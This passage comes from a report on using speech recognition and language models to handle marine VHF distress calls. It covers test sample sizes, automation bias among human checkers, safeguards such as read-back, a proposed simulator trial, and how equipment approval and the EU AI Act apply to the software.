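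Keeping a test private also helps prevent developers from training their models on it. The SeaAlert messages and the Fraunhofer dialogues are public, so developers of newer models may have trained on them, deliberately or not. A model trained on the test data can score well without being any better at handling real distress calls.

### The arithmetic of a perfect score

A system that makes no mistakes in a test may still have a substantial failure rate, because the test may not have been long enough for a failure to occur. If the true failure rate is p and the calls are independent, the chance of getting through n calls without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the test has not ruled out at 95% confidence:

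p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Calls without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 48 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 29,956 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

For more than about 30 calls, dividing 3 by the number of calls gives nearly the same answer.

Even if all ten dialogues that Fraunhofer's expert rated in a category were perfect, the failure rate could therefore still be one in four. *Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace* (2025), which used 250 real aviation calls with human transcripts and labels, is a better comparison for a future marine test. That much work is manageable, but even with a perfect score on 250 calls, the failure rate could still be more than one in 100.

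When a system makes mistakes in a test, its true detection rate could be higher or lower than the measured one. RoBERTa caught 80% of SeaAlert's 70 or so distress messages, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 69% to 88%. Luvini and colleagues' software caught 11 of 12 breaches, which is compatible with a true rate from about 62% to almost 100%.

A test of 2,995 calls with no failures allowed is also hard to pass. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000, half the target rate, would have only a 22% chance of passing. A rescue service could instead allow one failure in about 4,740 calls, or two in about 6,300. The service has to choose before the test begins, because extending the test after each failure until the result looks acceptable invalidates the 95% confidence level.

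A call counts towards the total only if it contains what is being tested. To show that software misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 distress calls, a developer needs 2,995 distress calls, however many routine messages the test also includes. If one transmission in 1,000 is a distress call, as in the earlier example, collecting that many from a live channel would mean recording about three million transmissions. Similarly, a test of how the software handles MMSIs can count only calls in which somebody says an MMSI.

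A low overall failure rate may also hide a higher rate in one group of calls, such as those in one language or from one type of boat. About 3,000 test calls without a failure can show that the overall rate is below 1 in 1,000. If those calls are divided equally among ten groups, the 300 in each can show only that the group's rate is below about 1 in 100.

No single rescue centre is likely to have 2,995 suitable recordings. A country with as many rescue operations as France might have enough in a national archive, if enough of those operations began with a recorded VHF call. Reviewing the recordings is less of an obstacle, since two officers who each spent two minutes per call would need 200 hours in total for 3,000 calls.

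### When 3,000 calls count as 400

The calculation treats each call as an independent test of the software, but calls from the same generator are not independent because they have similar wording and content. If the software can handle the way one language model describes flooding, it will probably handle the next 50 descriptions by the same model.

Statisticians adjust for this with a design effect. If calls come in groups of m similar ones, and ρ (rho) measures how closely results within a group resemble each other, from 0 to 1, then:

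Effective number of calls = actual number / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Suppose a developer makes 3,000 calls by writing 30 variations on each of 100 originals, and ρ is 0.2. The divisor is 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8, so the test provides about as much information as 440 independent calls. Even with a perfect score, the true failure rate could be 0.7%, seven times the 0.1% the developer might claim by counting all 3,000 calls as independent.

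The existing datasets all have this problem to some extent. The 5,000 Fraunhofer dialogues were expanded from 100 originals. SeaAlert's 1,872 messages came from one language model and one speech synthesiser, with about 17 messages for each voice. GPT-4o-mini both wrote the messages and extracted the details from them, so its own phrasing may have been unusually easy for it to interpret. Luvini and colleagues derived their 1,495 synthetic cases from only 255 real events.

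No adjustment can correct for calls that the generator never produces. The Fraunhofer filters reject every dialogue that does not open with three MAYDAYs, so even a million accepted dialogues would not show how software handles a caller who just shouts that the boat is sinking.

A better test would use calls from several generators, calls written by seafarers and a random sample of real recordings. It would report results separately for each source, so that averaging does not hide a much higher failure rate on one of them. DLR's 240 synthetic dialogues could be one source, since they use a different speech synthesiser from SeaAlert and include search-and-rescue traffic as well as distress calls.

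### Every update is a new system

A test result applies only to the exact system tested, including the speech recogniser, the language model, its instructions and its settings. Luvini and colleagues show how much the language model alone can matter by changing only the model that interpreted the transcripts and keeping the recordings, transcripts and rules the same.

| Language model | Breaches caught, out of 12 | F1 |
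|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8, 27 billion parameters | 11 | 0.85 |
| The same model, reasoning before it answers | 7 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 8 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters | 4 | 0.36 |
| The same model, reasoning before it answers | 4 | 0.44 |

Gemma 4 caught half as many breaches as Qwen 2.5, despite being newer and larger. Letting Qwen 3.8 reason first apparently made it worse, although reasoning often helps with difficult problems. With only 12 breaches, the difference between catching 11 and 7 could be luck, but the difference between 11 and 4 probably is not.

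After an update, the count of failure-free calls goes back to zero. The developer can easily rerun the same recordings through the new version, provided nobody has used them to improve it. Once engineers have studied a failure and corrected it, passing that call shows only that the correction worked. They need new calls to find out whether the system has improved in general.

Passing the test is also weaker evidence if the developer has made several attempts. A system that fails exactly 1 in 1,000 calls has a 5% chance of passing the 2,995-call test. If a developer tests 14 such versions, each on new calls, the chance that at least one passes is more than 50%. The developer should therefore report how many versions it tested. If the developer rents a model over the internet, it also needs a guarantee that the supplier will not replace the model without notice.

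### Do results from older models still hold?

The models in the two main studies are old by the standards of late 2026. RoBERTa dates from 2019, and Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini from 2024, so some of their failures are probably weak evidence about current models. Akdeniz and Nakilcioglu describe their Llama as the base model, which normally means a version that has not been trained to follow instructions. If so, its score of zero when given only instructions is a poor guide even to the chat models of 2024. RoBERTa also failed on all three drill messages, an error a stronger model might well avoid, since recognising the words "this is an exercise" takes only ordinary reading.

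Changing the model would not fix other failures. A newer model fine-tuned on the Fraunhofer dialogues would still learn to give the ship's name once instead of three times, because the examples give it only once. A better language model also cannot read digits missing from its transcript, and SeaAlert's reviewer could match only about a fifth of the MMSIs.

But the missing digits may still be audible in the recording. To find where information is lost, a developer could give the same language model three versions of each call: the original script, a human transcript of the noisy audio, and the speech recogniser's transcript. Suppose that, out of 1,000 calls with an MMSI, the model extracts it correctly from 990 scripts, 900 human transcripts and 600 machine transcripts. Then about 10 errors come from the language model, 90 from sound that people could not make out, and 300 from the recogniser.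 A better language model could remove at most those 10, while a better recogniser, or a model that listens to the audio directly, could remove many of the 300.

The 90 are the hardest cases. Software may occasionally catch a sound that people miss, but if static has completely covered a digit, a guess will be right about one time in ten. A more capable model may only make the wrong guess more convincing. The missing information has to come from another source, such as the caller repeating it or a DSC alert. Li and colleagues cite aviation research in which combining radar tracks with the audio helped identify aircraft more accurately.

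Chung compared Qwen2.5-Omni, a newer language model that takes audio directly, with a fine-tuned version of Whisper. On the apparently simulated speech, the error rate was 1.18% for Qwen2.5-Omni and 3.12% for Whisper. On the real Czech recordings, Qwen2.5-Omni's error rate was 16.70%, barely better than the 17.56% that earlier researchers reported for the same collection, although they scored all of it and Chung scored only part. Qwen2.5-Omni's advantage on clean speech had largely disappeared on real radio, though it is a fairly small model and the strongest models of late 2026 could do better.

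No one appears to have published a test of a late-2026 model on real marine distress calls. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Research and Development Center* (2026), a press release from June, describes the closest thing to one. Researchers in Boston were evaluating VoiceBrain's live radio transcription during preparations for Sail250, a large gathering of ships. The prototype lets watch officers check what they heard against the text, and the researchers eventually want an AI system to combine that text with radar, cameras and AIS. The release contains no error rates. A busy harbour would provide much overlapping speech and many unfamiliar ship names, but probably very few distress calls, so even good results from Boston would leave the rate of missed MAYDAYs largely unknown.

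## Whether the watch officer catches the model's errors

VoiceBrain's prototype in Boston relies on watch officers to compare its text with what they heard. The two main studies of distress calls also rely on a person to check the output. Atia and colleagues support using their models only as decision-support tools and call human oversight "essential". Akdeniz and Nakilcioglu describe tools "designed not to replace operator judgment". Neither team tested how many of its software's mistakes a watch officer would catch.

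The watch officer's ability to catch the model's errors matters as much as the model's own accuracy. If the model gets the position wrong in 10% of calls and officers catch nine in ten of those errors, rescuers receive a wrong position in 1% of calls. If officers catch only three in ten, rescuers receive a wrong position in 7% of calls.

### What happens when people check a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research on the errors this bias causes. People may follow wrong advice, like an officer who sends a lifeboat to a mistranscribed latitude. They may also miss a problem the software did not flag, like an officer who overlooks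 a faint MAYDAY because the screen stayed blank. In alarm fatigue, by contrast, people stop responding to true alarms after many false ones.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the largest measured effect, which comes from a study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

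Training in AI does not prevent the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour AI course that included evaluating AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than the others, after adjustment. This difference is averaged over all six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the difference on those cases was about 28 points. Only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who did may have been larger.

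Other studies found weaker effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether more than 25% of the cells in a sample were tumour cells, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments, they switched from a right answer to a wrong one 38 times (7%) and from wrong to right 29 times. The 7% understates the risk from bad advice, because the 560 include cases where the advice was correct. Time pressure did not make switches from right to wrong more common, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

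*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers some reassurance that watch officers would catch a model's errors. Nine of the studies it covers found automation bias and four did not. Many of the nine tested online workers with no stake in the task, while all four that found no bias tested experts on realistic work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found no sign that doctors were copying the model's assessments into their notes. The trial's method could detect wholesale copying but would probably miss an occasional wrong detail, which is the main danger in a distress call.

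Checking a transcript differs from checking a diagnosis, and people can be good at it. *For the record* cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in machine-transcribed medical notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In a simulation, though, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, far longer than a MAYDAY call lasts. The review also warns that omissions are hard to spot. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify. A watch officer who cannot replay a call can check the transcript only against memory.

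### The Copenhagen trial

The closest field experiment took place in Copenhagen's ambulance dispatch centre from September 2018 to December 2019. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of software that transcribed emergency calls and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. The sooner a dispatcher recognises an arrest, the sooner they can talk the caller through chest compressions.

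Whenever the probability passed a set threshold, a random number generator determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert. In the intervention group, a prominent message appeared on the main screen. The dispatcher could ignore it or immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor. In the control group, the software recorded the time of the alert but did not show it.

The software processed 169,049 calls and flagged 5,847, of which 5,242 entered the trial. The researchers then excluded all the false alarms and some other calls, such as repeat calls about the same patient. That left 654 cardiac arrests confirmed by a national register.

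| Result | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Recognised by the dispatcher | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Chest compression instructions started | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Based on the counts, the effect on recognition could be anywhere from a loss of about 2 percentage points to a gain of about 7, so the trial does not prove that the alerts were useless.

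Blomberg and colleagues' trial was also unlikely to detect the 10-point difference it was designed to find. Dispatchers who saw no alert already recognised 90.5% of the cardiac arrests that the software flagged, so even perfect recognition would have added only 9.5 points. Across all calls, including those the software did not flag, dispatchers recognised only 77.5% of cardiac arrests, so the arrests that the software detected were apparently also easier for people to recognise.

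In the result most relevant to a rescue centre, dispatchers missed 22 cardiac arrests while a correct alert was on the screen. False alarms are a likely reason, since 82% of the alerts in the intervention group were wrong. The software also gave no reasons for its alerts, according to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* Yet Blomberg and colleagues calculate that following every alert would have increased the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by only 2.7%. They conclude that they should have trained the dispatchers more.

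### Later trials in emergency call centres

Lee and colleagues searched for studies of AI in ambulance call-taking and dispatch published up to August 2026 and found only two randomised trials, including Copenhagen's. They rated one at high risk of bias and had some concerns about the other. Most newer studies test software on old calls. For example, *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a Norwegian model retrospectively.

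The other trial ran in two Swedish regions from 2021 to 2024. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied moments when several low-priority patients were waiting and one ambulance became free. The dispatcher pressed a button to compare the patients. In a random half of cases, the screen then marked the patient a model rated most at risk. Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the sickest patient, judged by vital signs measured later, in 68.3% of the 660 cases with the marking and 62.5% of the 585 without it. Choosing at random would have picked the sickest patient in 55.7% of cases.

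The gain is modest, and Spangler and colleagues warn that changing the random numbers used to fill in missing data can make it statistically insignificant. The effect on dispatchers' behaviour is much clearer. They chose the model's preferred patient 80.9% of the time when they could see the marking and 54.0% when they could not.

The marking was red when the model's confidence was high and orange when it was not. Dispatchers followed red and orange markings almost equally often (81.7% and 80.3%), although the red ones were right 78.5% of the time and the orange ones only 67.4%. A colour code therefore does not guarantee that people will check doubtful answers more carefully.

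Swedish dispatchers may have been more willing to follow the software because they had asked for its advice, whereas the alerts in Copenhagen interrupted the dispatchers there. The Swedish cases were also less urgent, so following a wrong suggestion probably seemed less risky.

### What carries over to a radio watch

Copenhagen's dispatchers, like watch officers, had to recognize a rare emergency in live speech under time pressure. Their response to false alarms is therefore a reason for concern about any plan to highlight possible distress calls on a screen, since most of those alarms could also be false.

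But every caller in Copenhagen was already talking to a dispatcher. At sea, software might detect a call that nobody heard, where the alternative to an imperfect alert is no response at all. The Copenhagen result provides little evidence about that use, which could be the most valuable one.

The trials also tested simple advice, such as "possible cardiac arrest", that a dispatcher could weigh against the conversation. A wrong digit in a latitude does not look suspicious, so the experiments with planted errors are a better guide for extracted names and positions. They suggest that officers would accept many of these errors.

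On VHF, unlike on a phone line, each person has to wait for the other to release the transmit button before speaking, so every question takes longer. Each question also occupies a channel that another ship may need, and the caller may have only one chance to speak before the radio floods.

### Making the check real

The officer should write down the ship's name and position before the software displays its version. *Trusting the Tool* reports that deciding before seeing the machine's answer reduces over-reliance. The software can then highlight any differences between the two versions. This does not work for calls the officer missed, which need to be replayed.

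Each extracted field should have a button that plays the few seconds of audio it came from. A full transcript with one long recording is much less useful, because the officer does not have time to find the right moment.

Showing the model's confidence in each field may help, despite the Swedish result. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of 72 doctors in which half of ChatGPT's recommendations contained planted errors. Doctors who also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations. The traffic-light rating averaged the ratings of three different language models. On a distress channel, three models reading the same faulty transcript could all rate the same wrong digit highly, so the rating needs to draw on the audio,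 for example by comparing the outputs of two speech recognisers.

When confidence is too low, the software should leave the field blank, which prompts the officer to ask. If the caller does not know the answer, IMO's standard reply is "No information". The software should record that reply so that another officer does not repeat the question.

Reading the details back is the strongest check because it involves the person who knows them. The 2001 standard phrases have no fixed wording for a read-back, but an officer can build one from the rules for using them. For the *Marsh Harrier*, the officer could say, "Your position five-four degrees one-two minutes North, zero-zero-zero degrees two-zero minutes East. Is position correct?" The mate should answer with a full sentence, such as "Yes, position is correct".

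A frightened caller who speaks little English may say yes to whatever position the officer reads out. The officer should instead ask such a caller to repeat the position, and compare the two versions.

The times below are rough estimates for the *Marsh Harrier*'s call, based on the assumption that people speak two words a second and need about two seconds to switch between talking and listening.

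| Check | Added time |
|---|---|
| Writing down the name and position first | 0 to 5 seconds, since many officers already do this |
| Replaying the name, MMSI and position | 18 seconds |
| Looking at the confidence of three fields | 3 seconds |
| Asking for one missing MMSI | 12 seconds |
| Reading back the position | 15 seconds |
| Reading back the MMSI | 12 seconds |

Running every check would take about a minute, which is too long when a ship is sinking quickly. An officer who has an intact DSC alert can skip the MMSI checks and limit replays to fields that are doubtful or disagree with another source. But the officer should read back every spoken position, whatever confidence level the software reports.

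Suppose a transcription error puts the *Marsh Harrier* eight nautical miles from its true position. A lifeboat travelling at 25 knots needs about 19 minutes to cover that distance. A 15-second read-back that catches such errors saves time on average if more than about 1 position in 77 is that far wrong. This assumes that the lifeboat waits for the read-back. But the officer can alert the lifeboat crew first and correct the position while they are getting ready, so the check may not delay the lifeboat at all.

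### When the software stops

The Copenhagen software missed a quarter of all calls during the trial because its servers were too small for the load. Dispatchers could still handle those calls normally. A rescue centre needs the same protection, so radio audio must reach the loudspeaker and recorder without passing through the transcription software.

The watch officer also needs to see when the system has failed. In SeaAlert's extraction test, a lost connection to the language model produced an empty result, just as a transcript without details would. On a watch officer's screen, an empty form could mean that the caller gave no position or that the network was down. The software could play a short test recording into its own input every minute, without transmitting it, and show a clear warning if the right text did not appear within a few seconds. Text that appears late needs a visible time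 stamp, since an officer might otherwise mistake a three-minute-old position for a new call.

If the software fails, the officer returns to listening and writing by hand, so pen and paper must stay on the desk. Fraunhofer CML's *Maritime Radio Communication*, a product sheet for marFM, presents them as the problem that its software solves. Software that runs on a computer at the centre doesn't depend on an internet connection, but the officer still needs pen and paper in case it fails.

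Officers also need to stay skilled at listening through static. *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that automation bias can weaken competence by discouraging active reasoning. In the Swedish trial, dispatchers kept making some decisions without the model's advice, and the accuracy of those decisions did not change over almost four years. However, they used the tool only occasionally, while a transcript would be on an officer's screen throughout every watch. Regular watches with the software switched off would preserve the skill and show whether it was declining.

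Good records show which errors were caught and by whom. Blomberg and colleagues could count the 22 missed cases because their system stored the time of every alert, including those it hid. A rescue centre should keep the audio, the original transcript, each value as the officer first saw it, every later change and the software version. The log should also distinguish a position that the caller confirmed from one that an officer merely left unchanged. In the Channel disaster, the day shift relied on incorrect written records, so it would be reckless to use a machine-written log that obscures this difference.

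### A simulator trial

A trial could measure how many of the model's errors watch officers catch. Each officer would work three four-hour sessions in a simulated rescue centre, in random order. One session would have only the radio and the usual equipment. Another would add the transcript and a form filled in by the software. The remaining session would also add the safeguards: writing the details down first, replay buttons, confidence ratings, blanks and read-back.

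Every session would include 80 calls for help among routine traffic, with different but equally difficult calls each time. Actors would play the callers over a degraded radio channel, because a recording cannot answer questions or take part in a read-back. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) applies a regulated competency framework for controllers, but had to leave out the skill of verifying read-backs because its simulation replaced radio speech with text.

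With the software on, the screen would show a wrong position for eight of the 80 calls, such as 20 minutes of latitude instead of 12. For a few others, it would show a wrong but similar ship's name or omit the call. Planting errors in half of the calls, as the ChatGPT trials did, would teach officers to distrust the screen more than they would at work.

The session without software is essential because people also make mistakes unaided. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested an assistant that displayed diagnoses while 13 doctors talked to simulated patients. When the assistant's suggestion was wrong, 55.8% of the doctors' diagnoses agreed with it if they could see it, and 38.8% did if they could not. The difference could be due to chance, and without the comparison the whole 55.8%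 would have looked like automation bias.

The main result would be the share of calls in which the officer passed rescuers a position more than a nautical mile from the true one. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares with and without the software, the usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting a difference is:

Calls needed in each condition = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose officers pass on a wrong position in 5% of test calls when unaided and 15% when the screen is wrong. The formula gives 137 calls. One officer's results tend to resemble each other, so if each officer takes eight calls and the correlation within an officer's results is 0.1, the number rises to about 233 calls, or 30 officers. Testing each officer under both conditions could reduce this somewhat.

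The researchers should also count errors across all 80 calls, because software can mislead officers in some calls and still reduce errors overall. Suppose officers pass on a wrong position in 15% of calls when the screen is wrong and 2% when it is right. If 10% of screens are wrong, the overall error rate is 3.3%, compared with 5% for unaided officers. The advantage disappears when about 23% of screens are wrong.

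The researchers would also measure the time from the start of a call until the correct position is in the log, and count how many new calls officers miss while checking an earlier one. Cusacovich and colleagues found that consultations took 10.7% longer with the assistant, and a similar delay could matter on a busy night. The researchers should also switch the software off without warning partway through a session and time how long officers take to notice.

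Blomberg and colleagues registered their trial in August 2019, almost a year after it began. A maritime trial should publish its plan before the first session, so that nobody can choose the most favourable measure afterwards. It should also test the officers again after they have used the software on ordinary watches for several months, because trust that builds slowly would not appear in the first three sessions.

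## Equipment approval, AI law and the safety case

Good simulator results would not settle whether a ship or a rescue centre may install the software. A cargo ship may carry a GMDSS radio only if the radio has official approval, whereas a rescue centre computer that displays a transcript needs no comparable approval. If the software also ranks calls by severity, however, the European Union's AI Act will impose duties on its developer and on the rescue service from December 2027.

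### Radios on board

Chapter IV of SOLAS requires a ship's flag state, the country that registers it, to type-approve every radio the chapter covers. In type approval, an authority or a body acting for it tests samples of a design, and the manufacturer may then sell radios built to that design.

IMO's performance standards define what the equipment must do. The current standard for VHF radios with voice and DSC is resolution MSC.511(105). The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) turns such standards into tests. IEC 60945 covers general fitness for use at sea, including heat, cold, vibration and electromagnetic interference. The IEC 61097 series covers GMDSS functions, with part 3 for DSC and part 7 for VHF voice radio. A laboratory can use these tests to establish that the *Marsh Harrier*'s radio sends its MMSI correctly and still works on a freezing bridge, but they contain no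 method for measuring whether a generated sentence is true.

The EU's Marine Equipment Directive applies the international standards to ships under EU flags. An independent organisation, called a notified body, examines the design and checks production, and the approved radio carries a ship's-wheel mark. Britain runs a parallel scheme with its own approved bodies and a Red Ensign mark. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission certifies GMDSS radios under rules that incorporate IMO and IEC standards.

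According to Bureau Veritas' *Class & statutory*, the 2024 revision of chapter IV uses general terms for GMDSS technologies and is meant to let ships use modern communication systems. New radio equipment still normally needs its own performance standard. IMO's *Report Of The Maritime Safety Committee On Its 111Th Session* lists one from May 2026 for the VHF Data Exchange System, which sends data over marine VHF. No such standard appears to exist for software that interprets or composes distress calls, so a manufacturer seeking approval for that function would have nothing to test it against.

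### Software that only gives advice

A tablet kept beside the radio to suggest phrases probably falls outside type approval, because SOLAS chapter IV does not require ships to carry one. But another part of SOLAS requires bridge equipment to be tested for electromagnetic compatibility and forbids portable devices that may affect navigation systems. An inspector could therefore object if the tablet disturbed the radar, but would have no standard for judging the phrases it suggests.

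Different requirements apply if the manufacturer builds the same model into the radio. IMO's general requirements for GMDSS equipment, resolution A.694(17), allow extra functions, but using them should not degrade the equipment's performance. As far as practicable, a fault in them should not degrade it either. For example, a language model that freezes must not stop the mate from pressing the distress button. The manufacturer would also have to clear significant changes to the approved design with the approval body. This is workable for radio software updated every few years, but it would be a heavy burden for a model updated every few months.

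A model that could transmit would fall fully within the approval rules, and would also raise the question of the master's authority.

Classification societies, which set technical rules for ships and inspect ships against them, have their own requirements for software. Their international association, IACS, sorts computer systems into three categories in its Unified Requirement E22. Failure of a category I system creates no danger, while failure could eventually create danger in category II and immediately in category III. For the two higher categories, the society examines how the supplier develops the software, tests it and controls changes to it.

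This would suit a distress tool well, but E22 excludes the radio systems that SOLAS chapter IV requires, because statutory rules already cover them. The advisory tablet could fall outside both sets of rules, because it is not a required radio and a classification society may not regard it as one of the ship's own control or safety systems.

A closer fit is DNV-RP-0671, a recommended practice for AI-enabled systems in general, which the Norwegian classification society DNV published in 2023. Developers who follow it make explicit claims about a system and support them with evidence throughout the system's life. It is voluntary unless a contract or an authority requires it. It does not set a maximum error rate for a ship's position, so the developer and the rescue service would have to justify one themselves.

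### Which shore systems count as high-risk

The AI Act places most of its obligations on systems it classes as high-risk. Point 5(d) of Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, covers systems "intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls by natural persons" (quoted in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III*, 2026). It also covers systems that dispatch emergency services or set priorities for dispatching them. The entry introduces police, firefighters and medical aid with the word "including", so sea rescue almost certainly counts. A spoken MAYDAY is a call by a natural person even when a company owns the ship.

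The European Commission has published examples of both categories. None involves a ship, but several resemble the jobs discussed for rescue centres.

| Job ashore | Likely classification | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing a call and picking out keywords | Outside point 5(d) | Transcribing poor-quality calls or panicked callers |
| Extracting identity, position and persons on board | Outside, or inside but exempt | Transcription, or a factual display for commanders at an emergency |
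| Rating a call's severity | High-risk | Sorting calls to the emergency number 112 by urgency |
| Flagging which waiting call to answer first | High-risk | Alerting staff to life-threatening calls in a queue |
| Simulating emergencies to train staff | Outside point 5(d) | Simulated disasters for first responders |

A severity classifier stays on the high-risk list even if a watch officer remains in charge. In the Commission's queue example, the system is high-risk although the call-taker makes every decision. The classifiers that Atia and colleagues describe as decision support would therefore be high-risk if a European rescue centre used them on live calls. The call classification that Vaiata's founder describes would probably be high-risk too.

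The high-risk boundary is hardest to draw for systems that pick out keywords. The Gothenburg system, which marked words such as "sinking" in its transcript, resembles the European Commission's transcription example. But another of the Commission's examples is an assistant that transcribes calls and detects keywords that might indicate a medical emergency, which is high-risk because it helps classify the call by severity. The difference seems to be whether the output shows the officer how serious the call is, and a word in bold red type comes close to doing that.

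The same problem arises when software extracts information for the "nature of distress" field. It reports a fact when it copies the caller's words, such as "water in the engine room", but it has arguably begun to classify the call when it chooses between "flooding" and "sinking".

If extraction falls within point 5(d), the developer could rely on an exemption for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, but would have to document why it applies. In the Commission's examples on public benefits, this exemption covers software that transcribes and summarises an interview, partly because the official was present and can check the summary. By the same reasoning, the developer has a stronger case for the exemption when the officer heard the call than when nobody did, although the software could help most with missed calls.

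These examples come from draft guidelines that the Commission issued for consultation in May 2026, and it does not appear to have published a final version. Even the final guidelines will only be the Commission's interpretation of the Act, and a court could interpret it differently.

### Duties and dates

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. A severity classifier at a rescue centre is a stand-alone system, so the December 2027 date applies.

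From then on, the provider (normally the developer) must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep technical documentation, and build in automatic logging. The system must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and its training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative. That would be hard to argue for a classifier trained and tested only on synthetic calls. The provider must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of automation bias, which the Act names explicitly.

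After a serious incident, the provider generally has 15 days to report it to the authorities, or 10 if somebody died.

The provider of this kind of system carries out the conformity assessment itself, so no outside body has to examine the software that determines how soon an officer hears the *Marsh Harrier*'s call. A notified body does have to examine the ship's radio if the ship flies an EU flag. A rescue service that wants an independent assessment of the software will have to require one in the contract.

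The rescue service must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to trained people with the authority to overrule the system, and keep the logs for at least six months. Before first use, it must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights. A coastguard's assessment should include whether the classifier works as well for migrants in an inflatable boat as for a ferry's officers.

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, shows that the AI Act covers providers who place systems on the EU market, wherever they are established. A supplier outside Europe, such as VoiceBrain, would therefore have to comply if it sold a severity classifier to a rescue centre in Ireland.

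A rescue service can also take on the provider's duties by accident. If it buys a transcription tool that is not high-risk and then uses the output to rank calls automatically, it has changed the tool's intended purpose, and the Act may treat the service as the provider. Centres that adapt their own software should therefore record what each tool is for.

Few duties apply to tools below the high-risk level. One is to support staff in learning about AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) introduced it to replace a stricter duty to ensure that staff are sufficiently informed.

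### Why a ship's radio is treated differently

The EU AI Act's high-risk requirements apply alongside some existing EU product laws, but most of the Act does not apply directly to products covered by the Marine Equipment Directive. Instead, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it sets technical specifications and test standards for marine equipment. AI in an approved ship's radio would therefore have to meet those requirements only once they were written into a marine standard.

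A VHF radio sold for a yacht usually comes under the Radio Equipment Directive, which is in the first group. The same distress-detection feature could therefore face the Act's full requirements on a yacht and almost none of them directly on a cargo ship, but only if the feature is a safety component and the yacht's radio needs an outside assessment. Many radios do not need one.

The amended law also narrows the meaning of "safety component". The European Parliament and Council explain that such a component must be intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, and that systems solely for user assistance or convenience do not qualify. A phrase prompter looks like user assistance, while software that detects flooding from speech on the bridge and raises the alarm clearly has a safety purpose.

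A monitor that warns the mate about a missing position could be a safety tool or a convenience, depending on the intended purpose its provider specifies. This gives developers a reason to present a safety tool as a convenience. Shipowners should be suspicious of a product that is advertised as making distress calls safer but described in its legal documents as a writing aid.

### Britain and the United States

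Britain has no general AI law comparable to the EU's. His Majesty's Coastguard could buy an extraction tool under ordinary rules on procurement, data protection and equality. The government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard also requires public bodies within its scope to publish descriptions of certain tools. None of these rules sets a minimum accuracy for tools that process distress calls, so the only accuracy requirement would be whatever the Coastguard wrote into the contract.

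The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute either, but federal agencies have internal rules. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, presumes that AI is "high-impact" when it is used for safety-critical functions in areas such as emergency services. Agencies must test such systems before deployment, assess their impact, monitor them, train operators and provide human oversight. The memorandum allows waivers and exempts some limited pilots, which might include the VoiceBrain trial in Boston.

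Whether field extraction is "high-impact" depends on how much a decision relies on it. The Coast Guard could reasonably assume it is, because a position on the screen may determine where a helicopter goes. Like the British rules, the memorandum leaves the acceptable error rate to the agency.

### The code for crewless ships

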